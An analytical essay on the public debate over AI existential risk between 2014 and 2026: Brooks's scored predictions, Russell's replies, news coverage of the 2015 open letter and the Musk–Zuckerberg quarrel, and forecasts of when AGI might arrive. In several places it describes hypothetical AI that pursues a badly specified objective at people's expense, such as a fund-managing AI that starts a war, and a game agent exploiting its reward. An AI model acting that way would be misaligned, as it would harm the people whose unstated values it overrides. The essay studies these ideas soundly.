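The error that bears most directly on existential risk is to imagine a future machine in an otherwise unchanged world, as the film *Bicentennial Man* does when a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks thought that people who feared a takeover made the same mistake. Long before any evil superintelligence, there would be annoying machines, then "really grumpy" ones, then ones that were belligerent but less so than the superintelligence. People would adjust the machines and the world along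 the way, so the challenges would not be "sudden and unexpected".

This is a stronger argument than the one about centuries, because it still works if advanced AI comes soon. It depends on progress being gradual, which Bostrom doubted, and on people responding to each annoyance by making the machines safer. Waymo's experience in San Francisco is a small test. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened thousands of traffic signals. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested human confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. The company promised an update that would let the cars navigate "more decisively". Brooks reads this as removing a safety check. People learned from the failure, as he had said they would, but they responded by supervising the cars less.

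Brooks also complained that people kept telling him he did not understand how powerful artificial general intelligence would be. He called this a faith-based argument that no one could refute, because nobody knows what properties such a system would have. He was right to reject stories in which the machine can do anything, but this uncertainty also means that nobody knows it will be safe.

### Would a clever machine understand the harm?

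In the IEEE Spectrum article where he compared AI to an approaching asteroid, Russell also addressed what he called the most explicit critique of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It came from Brooks, who had claimed that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans".

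Russell answered that such behaviour was possible and, on Brooks's own terms, inevitable. If the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, as Brooks supposes, then the goal must have left out something that people value. The machine may know that it is causing the problems, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them.

Russell has the better argument in this exchange. Brooks is very likely right that a program could not manipulate a society without a good model of its people, but this doesn't answer the orthogonality thesis, which is about a machine's goals rather than its knowledge. A con artist succeeds because he understands his victims well. Brooks had said in 2014 that an evil machine would need to understand human motives, and by that account, such understanding makes harm easier to do. Dileep George's argument about the robot that dries up the oceans has the same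 problem.

Still, "inevitable" applies only to a machine that pursues a fixed goal as far as it can. Engineers could build one that uses its understanding of people to work out what they would object to and avoid doing it. Russell's own research aims at something close to this. Brooks's observation is reassuring for such a machine, because anything clever enough to be dangerous would also be good at recognizing harm. But somebody would still have to give it the aim of avoiding harm, and Brooks leaves out that step.

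### The list of 1 January 2018

The list has 43 entries, of which 18 are about cars, 14 about robots and AI, and 11 about spaceflight. "NET 2028" means something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028" means it will happen by then. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He has promised to keep reviewing the list until then.

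Brooks leaves the original wording and dates of his predictions alone. When a predicted year has passed, he colours it to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and explains why in a comment. In January 2025 he added a verdict called "hemming and hawing", for something that seems to have happened early but isn't, in his view, what everyone had been promising.

Brooks's newest review is *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026. In it, he settled seven predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open. The table gives a selection, with verdicts from his comments in that review and in the January scorecard.

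| Event | Date given in 2018 | Situation in 2026 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Accurate, called early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo aims for 10 | Accurate, called early |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | NET 2032 | Waymo "looks and feels like this" | Hemming and hawing |
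| A robot that helps the elderly physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task | Accurate, called early |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Accurate |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Fluent, but poor memory | Too optimistic |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Both companies have paused flights | Accurate on 2022, too optimistic on 2026 |
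| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence | NIML | | Open |

Brooks's best predictions are about cars. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives were making around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he reports that none has come true. People called him a pessimist in 2018, but he now thinks he was, overall, a little too optimistic. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, Hiltzik (2026) told Los Angeles Times readers to be thankful for him.

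However, the wording of the entries makes Brooks's score look more impressive than it is. Of the 39 dates in the parts on cars, robots and AI, 32 say that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a forecast counts as accurate however late the event is, even if it never happens. If one in ten much-hyped technologies arrived within ten years (an invented figure), someone who predicted "not for ten years" for all of them would be right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about them. Brooks does know a great deal, and the executives would have done better to follow his rule of predicting delay, but his score alone doesn't show how much of his accuracy came from his knowledge and how much from the rule.

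### Does it matter that he marks his own work?

Brooks grades his own predictions. This hardly matters for most entries, because the facts are plain. Electric cars, for example, had clearly not reached 30 percent of American sales. But several of the entries closest to AI depend on his judgment.

Brooks predicted a next big thing "beyond deep learning" and counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But language models are a form of deep learning, and he explains in the same scorecard that they are built on deep learning networks with many more layers. He can fairly claim that something big arrived in 2023 and that its key paper had already been published when he made the prediction, and he acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models. A strict grader would still call the prediction undecided.

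His verdict on Waymo also favours him. He concedes that the San Francisco service looks like the one he did not expect before 2032, but denies that it is driverless, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck. In July he relaxed this rule for the entry on 50 cities and let Waymo count, which didn't change the result because Waymo was nowhere near 50. If he relaxed it for the 2032 entry too, he would probably have been eight years too pessimistic. His other defence is that a Waymo still often won't drop him at his own door.

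Elsewhere Brooks grades himself harshly. He marked his prediction of a conversational agent as too optimistic, reasoning that language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. But ChatGPT has been able to carry notes from one conversation to another since 2024, so another grader might have given him at least half credit.

Brooks also makes mistakes. In his July review, he introduces his two spaceflight predictions by saying that events guarantee they "were correct", but a few paragraphs later he admits that he was too optimistic about one of them. Readers can notice this only because he publishes his reasons, which few forecasters do.

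The five predictions Brooks added in 2025, which cover the decade to 2036, will be harder to score. In one, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the score will depend on what he means by the word.

### Language models

Brooks thinks a language model has not learned facts and gives only "something that sounds like an answer". When he first used ChatGPT, for a programming job on a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist, then replied with an apology when he asked for the documentation.

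In January 2025 Brooks did not expect coders, drivers or scientists to be replaced soon, according to Wladawsky-Berger. A year later he wrote that coding assistants had made real progress, though in a "narrow use field". He attributes that progress to companies constraining the models, and doubts that more training necessarily improves them. He predicts that developers will surround language models with restraining mechanisms, most of them not yet invented, and that companies will compete over these.

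Brooks forecasts that controlling AI will be one of the field's main jobs for a decade, and that models can't safely go into use "straight from training". He has false answers in mind, not anything like a takeover. In 2014 he called worrying about evil AI an immense waste of time, but some of the work he now expects would be useful to people who do worry about it.

### From deployment dates to long-term risk

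In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks explained why he expects most things to be late. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. He says people go wrong when they see the speed of one process and expect the same speed from another.

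The same warning applies to anyone who cites Brooks's record as evidence about existential risk. He built most of that record by predicting the spread of hardware, which needs factories, supply chains and customers. Bostrom argues that the danger comes from a single very capable system, which might still be in the laboratory that built it. How soon such a system could arrive depends on the pace of research, and Brooks writes that once an idea works, major improvements can arrive "every six months or so". He also notes that copying software costs nothing if the computers to run it already exist.

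Most of Brooks's predictions about machine intelligence, such as when machines will match a mouse, a dog, or a six-year-old's understanding of people, are still open. In them, he also assumes that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did. Language models haven't followed that order. They write working programs but have nothing like a mouse's continuous life. Brooks could still be right about the mouse long after 2030, even if AI became dangerous through abilities that no mouse has.

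None of the 43 entries tests the claim about what a machine cleverer than people would do with a badly chosen objective, and correctly predicting the date of driverless taxis is no evidence about it. A rule that is right nine times in ten is very useful to an investor, but someone guarding against a catastrophe has to care most about the case where it is wrong.

At the end of 2017 Brooks nearly added a prediction of when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200. He left it off his list because he had no experience of pricing cryptocurrency, and he now reminds himself to make predictions only "in fields where I know something". He knows a great deal about getting robots to work in factories and living rooms, but nobody has any experience of machines that can outwit people, so his "few hundred years" estimate would not have met the same standard.

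## How news coverage weighed the two sides

Rodney Brooks's "few hundred years" was a guess, but it gave reporters a quotable answer to Musk and Hawking from a roboticist. Between 2014 and 2019, reporters usually contrasted famous people from outside the field with the same few researchers, and seldom said how many other researchers agreed with either group.

### Four kinds of article

Alarming headlines about AI relied on famous names. A typical example is Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, published on 12 January 2015, the day after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter. The article carried a picture of the Terminator and opened by saying that the signatories had promised AI wouldn't end humanity. They had made no such promise. AI Magazine later printed the letter and listed the earliest signatories in the order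 they signed. Musk was 37th and Hawking 46th, while Russell was first and nearly all of the first 35 worked on AI.

Articles meant to correct fears of AI set people who build it against celebrities. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune on 5 March, contrasted Gates, Hawking and Musk with five "voices" it presented as thinking the worries overblown. Jeff Hawkins, who ran the machine intelligence company Numenta, said that "there is no existential threat". Eric Horvitz did not expect people to lose control, and Michael Littman called the idea of computers turning on us unrealistic. But the economist David Autor explained why machines struggle to replace workers, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson discussed who is responsible when a drone fires. Only three of the five therefore dismissed the danger, despite the title's "many scientists", and one of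 them, Horvitz, had signed the letter asking for safety research. The worried camp included no AI researchers.

In a single-expert interview, no other expert responds, but the interviewer can still raise the opposing view. Brooks was the only guest on *'We Hardly Understand Anything'*, which the Boston radio station WBUR dated 1 June 2016. The station introduced it by saying he would explain "why Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are wrong to fear the future of robots", so it had adopted his conclusion before listeners heard his reasons. Will Knight's January 2016 interview with Bengio also had one guest, but Knight asked whether the long-term consequences deserved thought, and Bengio said they did.

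Researchers who worried about existential risk also complained about how journalists used interviews. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, objected on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that a Slate writer had used pieces of one interview to attack Russell. The writer said Russell ignored the question of whose values a machine should learn. Conn cited a talk from that January in which Russell had listed differences between people and cultures among the obvious difficulties. She added that bad press makes it harder to raise money for research. Bengio, on the other side of the debate, had told Popular Science much the same about alarmist articles.

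Long features presented arguments from both sides. The best example is *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), published in the New York Times on 9 June. It describes a debate that March between Brooks and Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, at a private conference in Palm Springs. Harris argued that competition might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni then came up from the audience and said that Musk's side consisted of philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that their view was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

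Readers could check that claim against the rest of the feature. Metz reports that DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety research groups by then, and that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, thought Musk and Zuckerberg were both extreme but wanted people to prepare while things were calm. He also recalls that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun thought such a program unlikely. Yet even Metz reduces Musk's fear to machines that "could turn against us", with *The Terminator* as his example. Later he presents OpenAI's boat-racing program, which collected points by spinning in circles, as a case of unpredictability. It better illustrates Bostrom's concern that a machine might pursue exactly the objective people gave it, but the feature never explains that concern.

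### Headlines on the open letter

The January 2015 letter is short and public, so anyone can compare the headlines with it. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* got the main recommendation backwards, since the signatories wanted "expanded research". The article itself was fairer, mentioning the hope of ending disease and poverty and the need to study AI's effects on jobs. Then, under the subheading "Rampant AI", it added Hawking's warning from December 2014, which was not in the letter.

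CNET's story was more dramatic. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". He also wrote that machines would become smarter than people, "when -- not if", although the letter contained no such forecast. In the same sentence he said such a computer was decades away, which most of the researchers who dismissed the risk would have accepted. The science site Phys.org ran a calmer headline the same day, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

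| Outlet | Headline's claim | Letter's text |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | Experts pledge to "rein in" AI research | Recommends more research and contains no pledge |
| CNET | Experts want to "protect mankind from machines" | AI systems "must do what we want them to do" |
| Silicon Republic | Musk and Hawking sign a "deal" to stop AI ending humanity | Contains no deal and does not mention extinction |
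| Phys.org | Scientists urge a focus on safety | Calls for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" |

Erik Sofge, whose Popular Science article attacked the BBC and CNET, thought the errors were deliberate. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, posted on the forum Slashdot under the name malachiorion (2015), he said that reporters were getting the story "wrong on purpose". He offered no evidence of intent, and his Popular Science article suggested instead that reporters were working too quickly. The institute had also made careful reporting harder by keeping the press away from the conference in Puerto Rico and refusing to release a full list of attendees, whereas Musk's and Hawking's views were easy to find.

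Reporters were partly right about the institute, which, as the BBC explained, existed to head off risks that could wipe out humanity. But they attributed the institute's purpose to a document written so that people who did not share that purpose could sign it.

In August 2017, 116 entrepreneurs wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. The Guardian and the Washington Post reported that they had called for a ban on "killer robots". Simonite (2017) pointed out in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* that they had not explicitly asked for a ban in the letter, though one of its organizers had suggested that they had.

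Such coverage may have made researchers more dismissive. In the essay *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (2017), Rahtz, a young researcher in Zürich, argues that the celebrities' warnings and the articles about the Terminator made people in the field defensive. His example is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the eighth person to sign the open letter, who told a conference in 2015 that talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions was absurd. Rahtz worried that research on the risk would come to seem "silly", and that the field would then ignore any safer methods that research produced. One conference remark doesn't establish the cause, but it fits what Bart Selman told Sofge, that the letter's drafters were trying to calm a press that wanted the most extreme angle.

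### Musk and Zuckerberg in July 2017

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg first argued about AI in private. According to Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with LeCun and three other Facebook employees on 19 November 2014 to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask which researchers he could hire to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. By 2017 Zuckerberg was complaining in an open letter about "existential fear-mongering", according to SiliconANGLE (2017).

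The public quarrel followed Musk's appearance before the state governors on 15 July, where he called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, quotes him as saying that he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned. The governors could not check what he had seen. He urged them to regulate early, arguing that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street, when it would be too late.

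Musk also gave them a version of an example he had used in a documentary. An investment fund tells its AI to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI bets against companies that sell consumer goods, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, summarized this as AI leading to wars "if used unethically". But the fund's instruction is an ordinary one. Hardly anyone noticed that Musk had moved from talking about demons to making Bostrom's argument about incomplete objectives.

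On 23 July Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions in a live video from his garden. He said he was optimistic and did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he thought was "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* also reports him saying that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars. Two days later Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about a Facebook paper that had won a prize at a computer vision conference.

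Russell thought Zuckerberg's argument about cars was "precisely backwards". If AI had no benefits, he argued, nobody would build it and there would be no danger, and if people fail to control the danger, there will be no benefits. He noted that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. Reactors still supply a good deal of electricity, so the example supports the slightly weaker claim that an accident can greatly slow an industry's growth. In 2018, after two fatal crashes involving Tesla's self-driving technology, Musk used Zuckerberg's argument himself, scolding journalists for ignoring the deaths that the technology could prevent.

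Reporters mostly turned to academics who disagreed with Musk. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers", with no effect. Vanian cited this remark alone as a sign that "many other AI experts" agreed with Zuckerberg. In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks suggests regulating the self-driving system in Musk's own cars. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes a similar jab from Ryan Calo, a law professor, about a man who had died in a Tesla. Both men identified a real weakness in Musk as a messenger, but carelessness about car safety would not make him wrong about other dangers. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, exaggerated Brooks's standing by calling him the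 world's leading expert on AI.

The fullest set of replies is in Scharping's 2017 Discover magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, which includes long answers from five people.

| Person | On the danger Musk described | On what to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI | A distraction from jobs and weapons | No new regulator; study AI "guardians" that monitor other AI |
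| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | "Alarmist"; most of 300 researchers he surveyed thought human-level machines at least 50 years away | Regulate biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the use of personal data |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Not addressed directly; machines have only human values | Include more kinds of people in developing AI |
| Raja Chatila, IEEE ethics initiative | Putting growth ahead of society is the greater immediate risk | Make developers transparent and accountable |
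| Martin Ford, author | "Legitimate", but probably at least 30 to 50 years away | Do not restrict AI, partly because of competition with China |

These answers varied much more than "experts rebuff Musk" suggests. Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should regulate AI immediately, though for different reasons, and Ford thought Musk's concern deserved respect. None of the five addressed the investment fund. Li came closest by bringing up human values, but these do not solve the fund's problem, because its owners left most of their own values out of the instruction.

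Walsh expected a "healthy research community" to have worked out the safeguards in time, so he was not worried about superintelligence. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the research that Andrew Ng and others had called unproductive. Etzioni said that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Six weeks later, he proposed his three rules for AI in the New York Times. The two positions are just about compatible, since he had objected to a new agency rather than to all rules.

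Other outlets covered the quarrel as entertainment. Silicon Republic's *AI bunfight erupts* (2017) compared it to *Celebrity Deathmatch*, a television show in which clay models of famous people fight. An opinion piece in Quartz accused both men of running "self-interested marketing strategies" that polarized the public. Readers of such stories learned much more about the two billionaires' opinions of each other than about why a machine might or might not escape control.

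### Official reports as referees

In September 2016 Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, known as AI100, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its expert panel, which could seem neutral in the dispute, wrote that, despite what films show, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

Russell objected that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He wrote that the report gave no arguments or evidence for the claim, and he suspected that the panel had acted out of tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks.

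Russell was right about the missing argument. The panel's task was to consider life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it could reasonably say what was on the horizon, but that task didn't qualify it to say what was possible. However, Russell may have read the sentence too strictly, because a "race" of robots like those in films is a narrower idea than superhuman AI. The opinion was also less novel than he thought. In Etzioni's survey six months earlier, a quarter of the Fellows who replied had said anonymously that superintelligence would never arrive.

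The panel wasn't neutral either, since its 17 members included Brooks, Etzioni and Calo. Reporters who quoted one of them and then cited the report as confirmation would have been using the same source twice. The panel's sentence also didn't represent the views of everyone involved in the study, since Horvitz had included loss of control among its research topics.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the White House in October 2016, accepted the view of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, such as address existing safety and security problems and fund long-term research. It also recommended that officials watch for milestones that might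 show general AI was approaching.

This position was more careful than AI100's, and people on both sides could accept it. Etzioni cited the report with approval that November, and Bostrom's case for early research does not conflict with it. But the reasoning holds only when the precautions require little sacrifice, and it would not justify halting AI development.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, was harsher in January 2017. In a passage Rahtz quotes, it called the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed", because it saw no signs of a revolution in artificial general intelligence. Rahtz answered that the concern had never assumed that such a revolution was close. All three reports' claims about timing were well supported in 2016, but AI100 and JASON used them to dismiss a danger that did not depend on timing.

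### What researchers have counted

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. They had online workers rate paragraphs about AI for optimism and pessimism, and mark the hopes and fears in each. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but fear of losing control of AI became more common in the later years.

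Fast and Horvitz came closest to measuring existential risk, because their categories included loss of control and a singularity that harms humanity. But people can lose control of an AI system without endangering humanity, and Fast and Horvitz counted fears rather than the people who voiced them. Horvitz also took part in the dispute, though online workers did the rating.

Other studies also found more hope than alarm. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, examined 399 articles that five newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. Benefits appeared more often than risks, though the articles were more specific about risks. To test the complaint that journalists are biased against AI, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used a computer program to score the sentiment of decades of news stories. They stated their result in the title,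 *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence Does Not Support Claims of Negative Bias Against Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A sentiment score cannot distinguish fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, so their study casts doubt on the general complaint but reveals little about coverage of existential risk.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study by Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, analysed 760 articles from six British outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, while about 12 percent mentioned Musk, the best-known person warning about AI. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The main findings do not measure how often the articles discussed extinction.

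A more recent experiment tested the claim, made by Etzioni, Ng and Ford, that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Reading a headline is brief, and politicians with limited time may behave differently, but this is better evidence than the dismissers had for their claim.

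None of these studies recorded how often people who warned of existential risk and those who dismissed it appeared in coverage, how much space each side received, or whether the people on each side worked in AI. The balance of coverage therefore still has to be judged from individual articles.

### False balance in both directions

False balance is coverage that gives two positions equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. The best-known study of it, *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004), examined 636 articles on climate change published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientific assessments had already concluded that people were contributing to it.

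Applying this test to AI requires some knowledge of what researchers believed. Besides Etzioni's survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, in which about a fifth of those contacted replied. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that highly capable machines may pursue the wrong objective, then said how important the problem was and how valuable it was to work on it at the time.

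| Question | Answers in 2016 | Coverage that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Will superintelligence arrive within 25 years? | 7.5% of the Fellows said yes | Equal standing for people who expect it soon |
| Will it ever arrive? | 75% of the Fellows gave a date | Equal standing for people who call it impossible |
| Does Russell's argument identify an important problem? | 70% said it was at least moderately important | Only dismissers |
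| Is work on it now as valuable as other work in AI? | 63% said it was less valuable | Only warners |

Grace and colleagues also found that 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, while 12 percent wanted a lower one. This is consistent with the last row, because a researcher can rank a subject below others and still think it gets too little money.

Most experts agreed on the main question climate reporters faced, but AI reporters faced several questions, and expert opinion leaned in different directions on them. An article could be fair about when superintelligence might arrive and still mislead readers about whether there was a problem. For example, Etzioni's phrase "fringe argument" fairly described the belief that superintelligence was imminent, but not the belief that the problem Russell raised was real.

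News coverage gave too much space to two warnings that few researchers would have agreed with. Musk said AI was the greatest risk civilization faced, and Hawking said full AI "would" redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Headlines carried these warnings, but reporters could have turned instead to Russell or Shane Legg, who knew the field and usually gave their reasons.

The choice of Musk and Hawking also helped the dismissers. When an article sets Musk against Brooks, only Brooks has expertise in AI, so the reader naturally concludes that people who understand the subject aren't worried. The reader would see a dispute within the field if the article set Russell against LeCun instead. The coverage therefore made a few dismissers seem to speak for a profession that was divided. Brooks, for example, appeared in the WBUR, Axios, El Cronista and New York Times pieces, and sat on the AI100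 panel.

Some of the dismissers were outsiders too, and usually no one objected. Zuckerberg, like Musk, ran a company. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove any serious risk from AI. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but survive only because people let them.

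Quoting more experts did not solve the problem of how to weigh the two sides. Vox asked 17 people about AI in 2017, and the economist Bryan Caplan, one of those who were not worried, called the Terminator scenarios "just paranoid". Scott Sumner wrote on the economics site Econlib that journalists could assemble a long list of clever people on either side. In economics, he wrote, such a split means that nobody knows the answer, and if the same was true of AI, he was very worried.

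One of Sumner's readers replied that his worried "experts" were a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists, and wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. Sumner said their calm would not reassure him, because he would expect them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers. Both had a point, but neither could learn from a list of names how many researchers held each view. During the debates over climate coverage, the science communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody had suggested that reporters who cannot judge a dispute themselves should say where most expert opinion lies. Surveys made that possible for AI from 2016, though their response rates were low.

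### Employers and donors

Most of the people reporters consulted had a stake in AI. When Rappler covered Zuckerberg's remarks, it noted that Facebook was among Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI. Motherboard liked Brooks's 2014 essay but told readers that his company made a robot "whose only function is putting people out of work". Discover identified Fei-Fei Li only as the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, although she was also chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business.

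People who warned of the danger had interests too. The Future of Life Institute depended on donors who took the danger seriously, above all Musk. When a panel at Asilomar asked him in January 2017 how people could live alongside superintelligence, he said they needed a direct connection between brains and machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million in backing, to build that connection, which made the fear of superintelligence part of the case for one of his products.

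In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who runs an institute that studies global catastrophes, recalled that tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm of smoking to delay regulation. He thought AI companies could have a similar motive, and that the tactic would probably work because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. But he judged that most scepticism about superintelligence up to then was honest intellectual debate.

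His history of tobacco shows that the tactic is possible but is not evidence that anyone had used it on AI. Companies can also exploit alarm, as Ng accused them of doing in 2023. Commercial interest alone does not predict which position someone takes, since Musk and Zuckerberg both had a great deal of money in AI and disagreed.

A speaker's vested interest matters most when the audience has to rely on the speaker's word. Audiences had to rely on Musk's word that he had seen the most advanced AI, and on Domingos's that researchers knew which dangers were imaginary. But readers could judge for themselves whether the instruction in the investment fund example, to maximize a portfolio, leaves out something important.

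## Which judgments held up by the end of 2026

A reader in 2017 could see what was missing from the instruction in Musk's investment fund example, but could not check whether human-level AI was centuries away. By the end of 2026, enough time had passed to settle a few of the statements made from 2014 to 2019, and expert opinion had moved a long way on several others.

### Rules for the scoring

Scoring claims makes more sense than scoring people, because most of the people made several claims and were right about some. Each score should rest on what the person said at the time. Ng's "hundreds of years" should be scored as he said it, even though he later spoke of decades, and Bengio's 2016 claims should get no credit for what he came to believe in 2023.

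Humanity's survival so far is little evidence for either side. A worried researcher in 2015 might have given AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, but only a 0.1 percent chance by 2026, because they expected no machine to be capable enough before then. A colleague who saw no danger would have given survival to 2026 a 100 percent chance, compared with the worried researcher's 99.9 percent, so survival barely helps to choose between them. It does count against anyone who predicted that the danger would come earlier.

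### Centuries and decades

Ng and Brooks had spoken of hundreds of years, LeCun of decades and Etzioni of at least 25 years.

The best current forecasts come from panels and surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, give a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, though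 medians from different people do not combine exactly.

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It last asked in December 2024 and published those answers in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the medians.

| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
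|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years in the eight years between the earliest survey and the latest. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap between the two wordings. Only about 10 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading companies.

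The prediction of "hundreds of years" is now a minority view among forecasters. Nothing has refuted it, since other forecasts can't, and the median expert still gives a 20 percent chance that no system will be agreed to be AGI by 2100. Predictions of "decades" have held up much better. Etzioni's 25 years end in 2041, one year before the latest survey median.

None of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence by March 2026, and almost everyone would agree they were right. However, in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 5.9 percent thought superintelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The next date in the Fellows survey is 2041. The people Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave human-level machines a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022. None had arrived by then, which is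 consistent with a 10 percent forecast.

### What machines learned to do

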